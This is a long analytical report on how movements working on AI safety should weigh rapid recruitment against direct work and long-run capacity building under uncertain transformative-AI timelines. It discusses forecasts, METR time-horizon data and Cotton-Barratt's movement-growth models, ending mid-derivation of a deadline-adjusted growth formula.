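# Rapid movement growth or long-run capacity building when transformative AI may be near

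## The choice and the forecasts behind it

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to reshape civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. People who want its arrival to go well have to decide how much to do now and how much to invest in being able to do more later. An organiser with a fixed annual budget, for example, could enrol several hundred newcomers in a short online course, train a few people in depth under experienced researchers, fund safety research that starts next month, or save the money. The best choice depends a good deal on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows.

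A movement is a loose set of people and organisations working towards a shared aim. The two movements that have argued most about this choice are effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have, and the AI safety field, which tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes. Direct work is work on the problem itself, such as safety research or policy. Running the online course is not direct work, though some of its graduates may later do direct work. Rapid growth means adding supporters or workers as fast as possible, accepting less selection and training. The lag is the time between a person's first contact with the movement and their first useful work, which might be a few months for an experienced engineer and several years for an undergraduate. The plateau is the size at which a movement stops growing.

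"Capacity building" is harder to define. Some funders use it only for recruitment and training programmes, so a grant for the online course would count and a reserve fund would not. In its wider sense, it covers everything that increases or improves later work, including people, skills, organisations, trust and money. The wider sense suits the organiser's problem better because a hurried recruitment drive could raise the headcount but weaken the movement, for example by damaging its reputation or exhausting its mentors.

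### Why a near date cuts both ways

Growth compounds, so a movement of 1,000 people that grows by 30% a year has about 1,700 people after two years and nearly 14,000 after ten. The time recruits need to become useful makes the difference larger. If they need two years, someone who joins today contributes one year of work if transformative AI arrives in three years, and eight years of work if it arrives in ten. An earlier arrival therefore reduces both the number of recruits and the work each one does before then.

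But a near date also makes help that arrives in time more urgent, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and there will be fewer chances to correct a mistake. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which raises the value of direct work done now.

The organiser's choice depends about as much on how long each option takes to produce useful work as on when transformative AI arrives. Urgency counts against a long apprenticeship and seems to favour research that starts next month. But it could also favour the mass course, if enough of the several hundred newcomers already have the right skills and can begin within weeks.

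### Timelines are distributions

A person's "timelines" are their probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. Someone with short timelines puts most of the probability within the next few years. Ord chooses transformative AI as the threshold, over vaguer ones such as human-level AI, because people mostly want their plans to pay off before the world changes that much, and plans that mature afterwards are likely to be seriously disrupted.

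Ord works through a March 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early arrival. The forecast is a probability distribution over when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode, or single most likely year, was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. These dates are so far apart because the distribution has a long right tail, since AI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive decades later than most people expect.

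Ord also divided Kokotajlo's curve by US presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. An organiser who planned only for the most likely term would ignore about two-thirds of the probability. These chances change as time passes without AI arriving. If it has not arrived by the end of the current term, 72 percentage points remain, and 35 of them fall in the next term, so the chance for that term rises from 35% to 49%. If that term also passes without it, the chance for the following term is lower, at 35%. The yearly chance of arrival is the equivalent figure for a single year, the probability that AI arrives in that year if it has not arrived before.

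Confusing the mode with the median has already led people to misread a forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the year as a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

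### The forecasts in late 2026

A year after that note, the same group moved its expectations back to 2027. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting organisation behind the scenario, now forecasts two thresholds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think this will likely happen in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that the second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is awkward for a movement to plan around because some of its direct work aims to bring about such a slowdown.

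Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason was a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

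They then kept only the simulated futures in which the model reproduced the 1.7-fold figure. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on evidence from one company, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

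Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. "Superhuman AI" is a looser target than either of the AI Futures Project's thresholds, so the two groups may not agree about what will happen, even though their dates are similar.

People often use METR's best-known number, the time horizon, to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, though it isn't itself a forecast. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The agent's time horizon is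 the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent usually finishes much faster.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

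The growth rate in METR's trend is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is about four months of progress, which hardly matters to an organiser planning a training programme.

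However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. If anything, this means that the early part of the trend looks more impressive than it should, while the recent part still holds.

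It is harder to convert a time horizon into a date for anything that matters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that they didn't know what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or even whether any finite horizon would. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs are messier. For its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement, including one in which models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's staff judged none of the results good enough to use, but the best model reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

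The author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same point with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 times longer than the task lengths OpenAI saw in practice, and 41 times longer than Google's. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would set the early forecasts back by only about eighteen months. Naam's finding that the gap is growing is more damaging to them, because it would mean that real-world ability is improving more slowly than METR's chart suggests. However, the evidence that persuaded the AI Futures Project concerns the overall pace of research at Anthropic, which AI could raise by completing many short tasks even if it still fails at long ones.

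Naam's criticism doesn't include an arrival date, but other forecasters have given later dates. Ord reported in March that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had a median of 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human does. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038. All three forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic, and any of the forecasters may have changed their estimates since.

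Recent experience gives some reason to discount forecasts that transformative AI will arrive late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Professional-grade forecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This tested short-range predictions, and someone who underestimated the last 18 months could still be right that the final steps to transformative AI will take decades.

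The early forecasts have also been unstable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for one threshold moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. That threshold is when a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group reported little further change in August, but in November the forecast for the more demanding research threshold jumped to 2027. A training programme can easily last longer than the time between two such revisions.

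For the organiser, the spread of these dates matters more than any single date. A programme that starts in January 2027 and has a two-year lag produces its first useful work in January 2029. If the AI Futures Project is right, that is probably too late to help before AI takes over AI research, though perhaps not before the wider world changes. If Erdil's median is right, the same recruits have about sixteen years of work ahead of them. A sensible plan has to give some weight to both forecasts.

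The rest of the evidence concerns what recruitment and training achieve, and every kind has weaknesses. Mathematical models show exactly how a conclusion follows from a growth rate and a date, but someone has to supply both. Headcounts show how fast a movement grew but not how useful the newcomers were. Surveys of former participants give a better idea of usefulness, but people who stayed involved are more likely to reply, and without a comparison group it is hard to know what participants would have done anyway. Earlier movements provide complete histories, but few faced a deadline like this one. Funders and organisers have the most practical experience, but they are often judging programmes they paid for or ran.

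## Arguments about early and late work

In 2014, when most experts thought human-level AI was decades away, Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, about when people should do different kinds of work on existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He concluded that the movement should put more of the next decade's effort into growing and finding the right direction, and leave most specialist research until later. His reasoning still lays out the choice between recruitment and research well, but the forecast behind it has changed a great deal.

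### Growth first, research later

Ord's reason for waiting is that people are nearsighted about the future. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would prevent it. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then find that AI was not the most important risk, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that policy work would have achieved more. She could have chosen more useful work if she had waited.

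Four other effects make early work more valuable. Course setting means working out whether the movement is heading the wrong way, for example by training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists. The sooner a correction comes, the more effort it saves. Self-improvement means any lasting gain in ability that is easy to maintain, such as a degree, better time management or a more stable organisation. An early gain can be used for more years.

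Growth is work that produces more work later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought a movement could grow far faster, at double-digit yearly rates until most of the easily reached people had joined. An hour of early movement building could plausibly produce a hundred hours of later work. He also cautioned against growing as fast as possible, since rapid growth could change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse.

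Serial depth is the number of stages that have to happen one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are, and some research may also have to be done in order. Ord was least sure of this effect, partly because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

Ord then guessed that specific research in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. If both guesses use the same baseline, which he doesn't specify, an hour of work on growth in 2014 would have been worth a hundred hours of research that year. Neither of these rough figures was based on data, and Ord thought quantitative models might improve on them.

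The Global Priorities Project essay allows for some early research. A few specialists might need to find out whether a risk is real, and a field with no concrete results would struggle to raise money or win academic respect. But Ord valued this research mainly for its effects on direction and growth. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement building, to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work.

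These arguments depended on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The median was 2050 among respondents who ranked in the top 100 AI researchers. He took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

### What survives when only a few years remain

A shorter horizon reduces the value of growth the most. One hour of work has to compound at about 14–20% a year to become a hundred hours in 25 to 35 years. At those rates, it becomes only 1.5 to 1.7 hours in three years, or 12 to 33 hours if transformative AI arrives in 2045.

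Nearsightedness also matters less if transformative AI arrives soon, which weakens the case for delaying research. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) points out that in that case people can probably already name the countries and companies that will build the AI, the general techniques they will use and the politicians who will be in office. Someone who starts safety research now can test it on systems that may closely resemble transformative AI.

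The effect of short timelines on the value of self-improvement depends on how long the improvement takes. With three years left, a two-year degree leaves one year to use it, while an organisation that fixes its hiring process in a month gets nearly three years of benefit. Time matters in a similar way for course setting. There is less work left to redirect, but a movement that spends a year on the wrong plan loses a third of its remaining time. A few weeks of hard thought about strategy could still be very valuable, but a long programme of strategy research probably would not be.

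Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, matters more when less time is left. In 2014, with a 25-year horizon, researchers did not need to hurry to begin a two-year sequence of experiments. With three years left, they have to start within a year to finish in time.

Ord's framework therefore supports nearly the opposite priorities when the horizon is a few years, with specialist research first and only the fastest kinds of growth alongside it. In his Global Priorities Project essay, Ord recommended emphasizing growth for "the next decade", which ended in 2024. Even someone who accepted this advice in full and still expected human-level AI in 2040 would already be moving people towards specialist work.

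### How long a recruitment programme takes to pay off

Ord treated growth as a rate, which leaves out the delay before a new programme produces anything. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, listed the steps behind this delay. Organisers plan a programme, run it, revise it until it works and then scale it up. The programme needs several cohorts, because five can produce roughly five times as many researchers as one. The participants then need time to become capable researchers, and more time to do the research.

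Leong gives the example of a local AI safety group. The organisers take two years to develop good programmes and two more to scale them up, and the group then runs for five years. Its members take five years to become capable researchers and spend another five doing useful work. This adds up to nineteen years, so a group that started when Leong was writing would reach its full potential in 2041.

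The full benefit would take nineteen years, but some of it would come earlier. Suppose one cohort joins at the start of each of the group's five main years. Together they would eventually do 25 cohort-years of research. They would have completed 19 of these if transformative AI arrived fifteen years after the group began, but only one if it arrived after ten years, so a programme like this can lose almost all its value when the date moves by five years.

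Leong concluded that the urgent period for movement building might come well before the one for research, and might already have begun. He wanted people who would make good organisers to start straight away, and he wanted organisers of general effective altruism groups to hand over to competent successors and move into AI safety.

Thomas Woodside replied to Leong that these delays meant the best time to recruit students had already passed if timelines were short. Woodside expected movement building among undergraduates "to not matter at all" if artificial general intelligence was five years away. Abby Hoskin asked whether organisers who feared short timelines should instead move from community building to alignment research. Leong added a note to the essay accepting that the urgent period might be over, and said the essay's main purpose was to remind people with longer timelines how slow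 movement building is.

Woodside limited the claim to undergraduates. Technology executives, policymakers and established machine learning researchers already have the skills or authority that a student would spend years acquiring. Aaron Scher gave the example of a competition for good AI safety arguments, aimed at researchers at graduate level and above. He thought that kind of outreach could matter most within the last five years before transformative AI arrives. Having good arguments ready would help if a sudden advance caused a panic.

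This reply weakens the lag argument against recruitment in general, but outreach to senior people has drawbacks. Leong noted that organisers had focused on younger people for good reasons, since younger people have more free time and are more open to new ideas. A programme for senior people may reach far fewer people, and a clumsy approach could put off someone whose help would have mattered.

The five-year training period is also only an assumption. Another commenter, Justis, had the impression that many of the top safety researchers did strong work almost at once or after about a year. If so, it might be enough to find exceptionally able people, such as finalists in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and teach them a little about the field. But today's leading researchers are the ones who succeeded, and they may have been much faster than the average recruit. Follow-up surveys of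 training programmes offer better evidence on how long recruits take to do strong work.

### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

A movement that doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive has to divide its effort between preparing for early and late arrival. The simplest rule is to divide it in proportion to the probability of each. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that early arrival should often get more than a proportional share.

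If transformative AI arrives early, only the people already working on the problem can help, whereas a later arrival would give many others time to contribute, including some who are still at school. Extra work usually achieves less as the total grows, so an extra year of work should do more good if AI arrives early.

Cotton-Barratt made this precise by assuming that if nobody knows whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much in the smaller field, because its value is inversely proportional to the total.

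He defined "soon" as the next 20 years and "later" as the 50 years after that. For direct work, the value of extra effort on the soon problem relative to the later one is:

(chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. His colleagues thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but by these estimates, direct work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable.

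He then built a second model in which work matters only because it attracts more work. Effort on each problem grows exponentially, so a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when AI arrives. Under the same assumption about difficulty, a 1% boost is worth the same whatever the date, so the only remaining difference is how much work it takes to provide one. It takes less when people have done less work on the problem so far. His colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much past work as the soon problem. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives about 0.66, so on growth effects alone, work on the later problem was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the soon problem.

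The two models are designed to err in opposite directions, and Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between them. He drew only a weak conclusion in favour of more work on early arrival. The inputs varied so much that multiplying all the lowest estimates in the direct-work model gives 0.12, while multiplying all the highest gives 153. Most of the inputs came from five people who had not discussed them.

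The models are more useful for showing how the answer depends on the forecast. With the other medians unchanged, the growth model also gives a higher value to work on the soon problem once early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival. Many forecasters now think early arrival is far more likely than that. This is only a rough guide, because the other inputs will have changed since 2015 and a planner today would choose an earlier dividing line than 20 years. The growth model also assumes that new people start contributing at once, but a programme with Leong's delays would be too late for an arrival in the next few years.

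### Slow projects on two forecasts

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that projects with long delays can still be worth starting, using his own decision about whether to write another book as an example. He estimated that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and let readers absorb it. His median date for transformative AI was 2038, and he put the chance of it arriving within five years at about 1 in 5. The book therefore kept about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline.

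Ord thought people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a loss of a fifth is easy to outweigh. He guessed that if someone's best option took five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He did not think long projects are always better, because in some cases the present neglect of safety work matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

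Ord's examples of slow projects that succeeded include Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched it in 2009, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. Another example is AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found as a field when Ord met him about ten years ago, and which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that slow projects can have very large effects, but Ord picked them knowing they had succeeded. They also took ten years or more to reach their present size, so they are poor evidence about what a movement could build in five years.

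Long projects lose much more of their value on nearer forecasts. Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast had a median of 2030, which gave a five-year project starting that month a less than even chance of finishing in time. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues is more severe, with a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. A book begun in December 2026 would have its impact around the end of 2031. On that forecast, the chance of arrival before 2028 would alone remove 35–65% of the book's value, and the chance of arrival between 2028 and the end of 2031 would remove more.

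The table shows how much better a slow project has to be than work that is certain to pay off in time.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Value the slow project keeps | How many times better it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord's figure for five years) | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

Ord kept his 2038 median in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). He accepted that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but thought this hardly mattered if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. The table supports his view, since a project with 10 times the impact is still worth choosing when the chance of being too late is 80%. However, most projects that could have 10 or 100 times the impact would need many years of compounding to achieve it. A planner who uses a forecast that transformative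 AI is near to estimate the risk of being too late can't also assume the size that a movement would reach by 2045.

The book example also understates the loss for a training programme. A book may have much of its effect soon after people read it, but recruits contribute year by year, so a programme that only just finishes in time still loses much of its value.

These losses would be smaller if powerful AI took time to transform the world. Ord told Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might begin like a brilliant graduate, without the experience and relationships that senior jobs require. He thought it could need six months to 20 years to acquire them, depending on the job. A project that came too late to influence how companies build such a system might still influence how governments and businesses use it.

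### Weighing the years by leverage

Ord's calculation weights each possible arrival date only by its probability. But help may matter more in some years than in others, and tlevin uses the example of a two-year master's degree in public policy to show how much difference this can make.

The student would be enrolled from January 2027 to December 2028 and would then be 40% more effective through 2036. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2033, working straight away would provide seven years of impact. Taking the degree would provide five years at 1.4 times the rate, which is also equivalent to seven years. When tlevin replaced the single date with a probability distribution, the degree had slightly more expected impact.

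Some of the most important decisions about AI will come before transformative AI and some after it, so the next step was to ask when they will happen. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed a rough split of these decisions, with 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. On that split, a student who takes the degree misses the first 15% but has 40% more effect on the 45% that fall in 2029–2036. The gain of 18 points is larger than the loss of 15, so the degree is still the better choice.

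Then tlevin adjusted for leverage, arguing that early work is more neglected and easier to direct. Compared with work in 2029–2036, work before 2029 counted three times as much and work after 2036 counted a third as much. With these weights, the period before 2029 accounts for 44% of the total, and the degree is clearly the worse choice.

A weight well below three would produce the same result. The gain from the degree was 18 points and the loss was 15, so any weight above 1.2 on the years before 2029 is enough. This low threshold makes the conclusion robust if leverage really is higher now, but it also reflects an original advantage of only 3 points. The threefold figure came from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey, and tlevin said it could be completely wrong.

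The same adjustment affects Ord's book. If the 20% of futures in which AI arrives within five years count three times as much as the rest, the book loses 43% of its value instead of 20%. It would then have to be about 1.75 times as good as immediate work, which a strong project could still achieve.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the idea that early arrival always deserves extra weight. MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared how much good a person could do if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

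Much of their answer concerns what happens after humanity avoids a takeover by AI, because reducing the risk of takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. They estimated the chance of avoiding several other failures, such as a handful of people seizing control of almost everything or society locking in its values too soon. Both estimated that this future would be most valuable if transformative AI arrived in 2035. It would be about 30–50% more valuable than if AI arrived in 2027, mostly because a sudden transition makes extreme concentrations of power more likely. It would be 55–90% more valuable than if AI arrived in 2045, mostly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

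On these figures, a person should concentrate on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more in it than in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend effectively by the end of 2027, and new projects and researchers need time to develop. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour focusing on even later dates for work on making the future better once humanity has avoided a takeover.

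Taylor and MacAskill both said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the 2027 case first. Taylor's figure for the value of the future in the 2035 case was about four times MacAskill's, though their ratios between dates were similar. Their distinction between people and money depends less on these estimates because it is based on how quickly each can be put to use.

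Recruitment falls between the two. Forethought judges outreach to high school and college students much less valuable if AI arrives in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. It estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, the community's resources in 2035 would be two to six times what they were in 2027. Its influence might grow less, because governments and other philanthropists would also have eight more years to take the problem seriously. If their efforts grew just as fast, the community's share of the total would stay the same, and on Cotton-Barratt's assumption about difficulty, its effect on the outcome would too.

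A deeper disagreement is about how dangerous early arrival is. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney says that catastrophes may be concentrated in futures where AI arrives unusually soon, in which case someone who cares most about preventing them should focus on those futures. Leong raised the opposite possibility, that most of humanity's chance of survival lies in longer timelines. Both can be right about where the danger is. Early arrival deserves the most attention if it is risky but people can still change the outcome. If it is so dangerous that little would help, effort would do more good in futures with more time. Someone's view of recruitment can therefore depend on how hard they think AI safety is and when they think AI will arrive.

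### Whether growth can wait

A movement could avoid choosing by starting with the work that helps if AI arrives soon, then switching to slower projects if it doesn't. Delaney gives this as a reason to favour short timelines, because someone who wrongly prepares for early arrival still has time to make a new plan, unlike someone who wrongly prepares for late arrival.

The argument works well for tasks that take the same effort whenever people do them. A policy paper about unemployment in the 2040s will probably be no harder to write in 2030, and its author will know more by then. Forethought adds that direct work on early arrival builds a research community, which could move on to other problems if transformative AI arrives later. Direct work therefore builds some capacity even when nobody is recruiting.

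It works less well for growth, and Delaney makes an exception for community building because it needs a long sequence of steps that nobody can rush at the end. Suppose a movement could grow by 20% a year but stops recruiting for two years to concentrate on research. If AI then arrives late, the movement will be about 30% smaller than it would have been. Two years of extra research at a critical time might be worth that loss.

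The loss is greater if the recruitment programmes close in the meantime. Organisers find other jobs, student groups lose members to graduation and mentors stop setting time aside. If the movement then needs the four years in Leong's example to develop good programmes and scale them up again, the total delay is six years, and the movement ends up at a third of its potential size. The loss would be smaller if the movement was going to reach its plateau anyway, because it would then have time to catch up after a late start.

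The plan also depends on someone noticing when it is time to switch. Ord thinks the uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to go away until transformative AI is almost here. In 2028, a movement could easily face forecasts that again put even odds on arrival within two years. It would then have the same reason to postpone recruitment again. Three such postponements would add up to six years without growth, even though nobody had decided to give growth up.

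Some people think this has already happened. In a 2026 post, an Effective Altruism Forum user drew readers back to the Global Priorities Project essay and asked whether the movement had divided its resources well since 2014. One commenter replied that good growth programmes had lost energy, talent and money several times in the past decade, and that the movement was still too small for the problems it wanted to solve. This is one person's impression, and the movement may have gained more from the research than it lost in members.

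Ord would divide the work between people. He told Wiblin that the community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible period, but that individuals don't each need to hedge against all of them. In his view, people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior position over ten years shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first. He suspects that the AI safety community already leans too far towards early arrival, while tlevin isn't sure that its current balance is far from what the leverage-weighted figures imply.

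Recruitment programmes are slow to restart, which is a reason to keep some open even when most people are preparing for AI to arrive early. A small course with experienced organisers and a few committed mentors could expand within months if AI took longer than expected, and the movement would avoid the four years of rebuilding. Running the course would take some time away from research, but much less than a full recruitment drive would.

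## A growth model with a deadline

Whether recruitment beats direct work depends on how much work one extra recruit eventually produces. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, modeled this for young movements such as effective altruism. In his main example, one recruit is worth about 25 years of direct work. His model has no deadline. With a deadline three years away, the same recruit is worth less than a quarter as much, and just over one year of work if training takes two years.

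### Awareness and inclination

The model places every person on a graph with two axes. Awareness is how much someone knows about the movement. Inclination is how favourable they are towards it, or would be if they knew more. When a movement is young, nearly everyone has low awareness. People who know a lot about it are members if they like it and active opponents if they don't.

People mostly move along the awareness axis as they learn more, though their inclination may also shift a little. Members spread awareness and tend to make newcomers more favourable, while opponents tend to make them less favourable. An early group of opponents can therefore slow a movement's growth for years.

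Publicity, such as a widely reported stunt, makes many people aware of the movement without doing much to win them over. Advocacy, such as a persuasive newspaper article, reaches fewer people but improves their opinion of the movement. Which does more good depends on where the movement will end up, and Cotton-Barratt described four possible end states.

| End state | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
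| Saturation | The movement is large enough to do all the useful work, so it has no reason to grow further | Fundraising for a specific project |
| Collapse | People turn against the movement or lose interest, and nobody replaces them | Marxism |
| Controversy | Almost everyone knows about the movement, but only some people support it | Abortion |
| Acceptance | Almost everyone knows about the movement and agrees with it | Removing lead from consumer products |

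Under saturation or acceptance, the movement will reach a certain size whatever its members do. They can only speed this up, and publicity usually does that better than advocacy. Under controversy, the final size depends on what people think of the movement, so advocacy matters more. Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruism was probably heading for controversy.

### Why one recruit could be worth 25 years of work

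Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will stop growing at 100,000. If someone brings in 10 extra people, the movement moves one day ahead of schedule and reaches 100,000 a day early. Over its whole history, it spends one more day with 100,000 members and one fewer day with 10,000. The gain is 90,000 person-days, or about 250 person-years, which is 25 years for each of the 10 recruits.

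The same steps give a general formula:

extra direct work = (final size − current size) × time by which growth moves forward

The answer depends heavily on the movement's final size. One recruit is worth about 2.5 years of work if the movement stops at 20,000 members and about 2,500 years if it reaches 10 million. The formula also applies only if the extra recruits make every stage of growth happen earlier. Signing up ten people who were about to join anyway does not do this, because it leaves fewer such people to sign up next month. Cotton-Barratt suggested discounting that kind of outreach by up to a factor of ten.

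He also applied the formula to effective altruism, which he estimated had 3,000 people in 2015 and was growing by 10 a day. His median guess was that the movement would eventually do $3 billion of direct work a year, but the mean was about $10 billion because of a small chance that it would become enormous. Using the mean, and allowing for the many steps between hearing about the movement and joining it, he valued a recruit at $700,000. The median would have given about $200,000. He then cut the $700,000 to $300,000, partly because later work might be worth less.

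Cotton-Barratt said these numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", though he would have been mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. A commenter on his forum post would not have been surprised by a larger error, and doubted that the movement would become very large. Max Dalton, who then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote in 2022 that the line of thinking behind the model had shaped a lot of community building, mostly for the better.

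In November 2017, Cotton-Barratt added a correction saying that doubling a movement's size might produce much less than double the value, because larger movements spend more of their effort on communication and coordination, and extra work in the same area has diminishing returns. If doubling the membership raised output by 60%, for example, an extra member would add about two-thirds as much as the average member produces. He also noted that people differ in how much they can contribute to a problem, so the best size for some movements may be quite small, with nearly everyone who is very well placed to help and few others.

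### When a successful recruitment drive shrinks the movement

In Cotton-Barratt's second example, the movement again has 10,000 members and gains 10 a day, but it will eventually reach one million. A controversial campaign would bring in 300 people at once and permanently put off 1% of the people who might have joined. This would reduce the final membership by about 10,000, far more than the 300 gained. The campaign looks like a success if the 1% is calculated from the present membership, because that is a loss of 100 people.

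The 300 recruits put the movement a month ahead, which adds about 81,000 person-years of work by the time it reaches its plateau. Losing 10,000 members for the next twenty years removes 200,000 person-years, so the campaign loses more than twice as much work as it adds.

Small changes in opinion can have large effects on a movement's final size because most movements attract only the people most inclined toward them. Cotton-Barratt imagined a billion people whose inclination follows a bell curve. If only those at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average join, the movement has 72,000 members. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds 35,000, an increase of almost half.

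But he also listed conditions under which spreading awareness matters more than improving inclination. One is that early direct work is much more valuable than late direct work, which is true of any movement with a deadline.

### Adding the deadline

The extension of the model from here on, including the figures in the tables, is this report's own calculation. If transformative AI arrives on a known date, the movement's size on that date matters, rather than the size it would eventually reach.

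Suppose the movement grows at a steady rate g because its members recruit others. One extra recruit today then becomes a group of e^(gt) people after t years. Adding up the work this group does before AI arrives, T years from now, gives:

person-years from one extra recruit = (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

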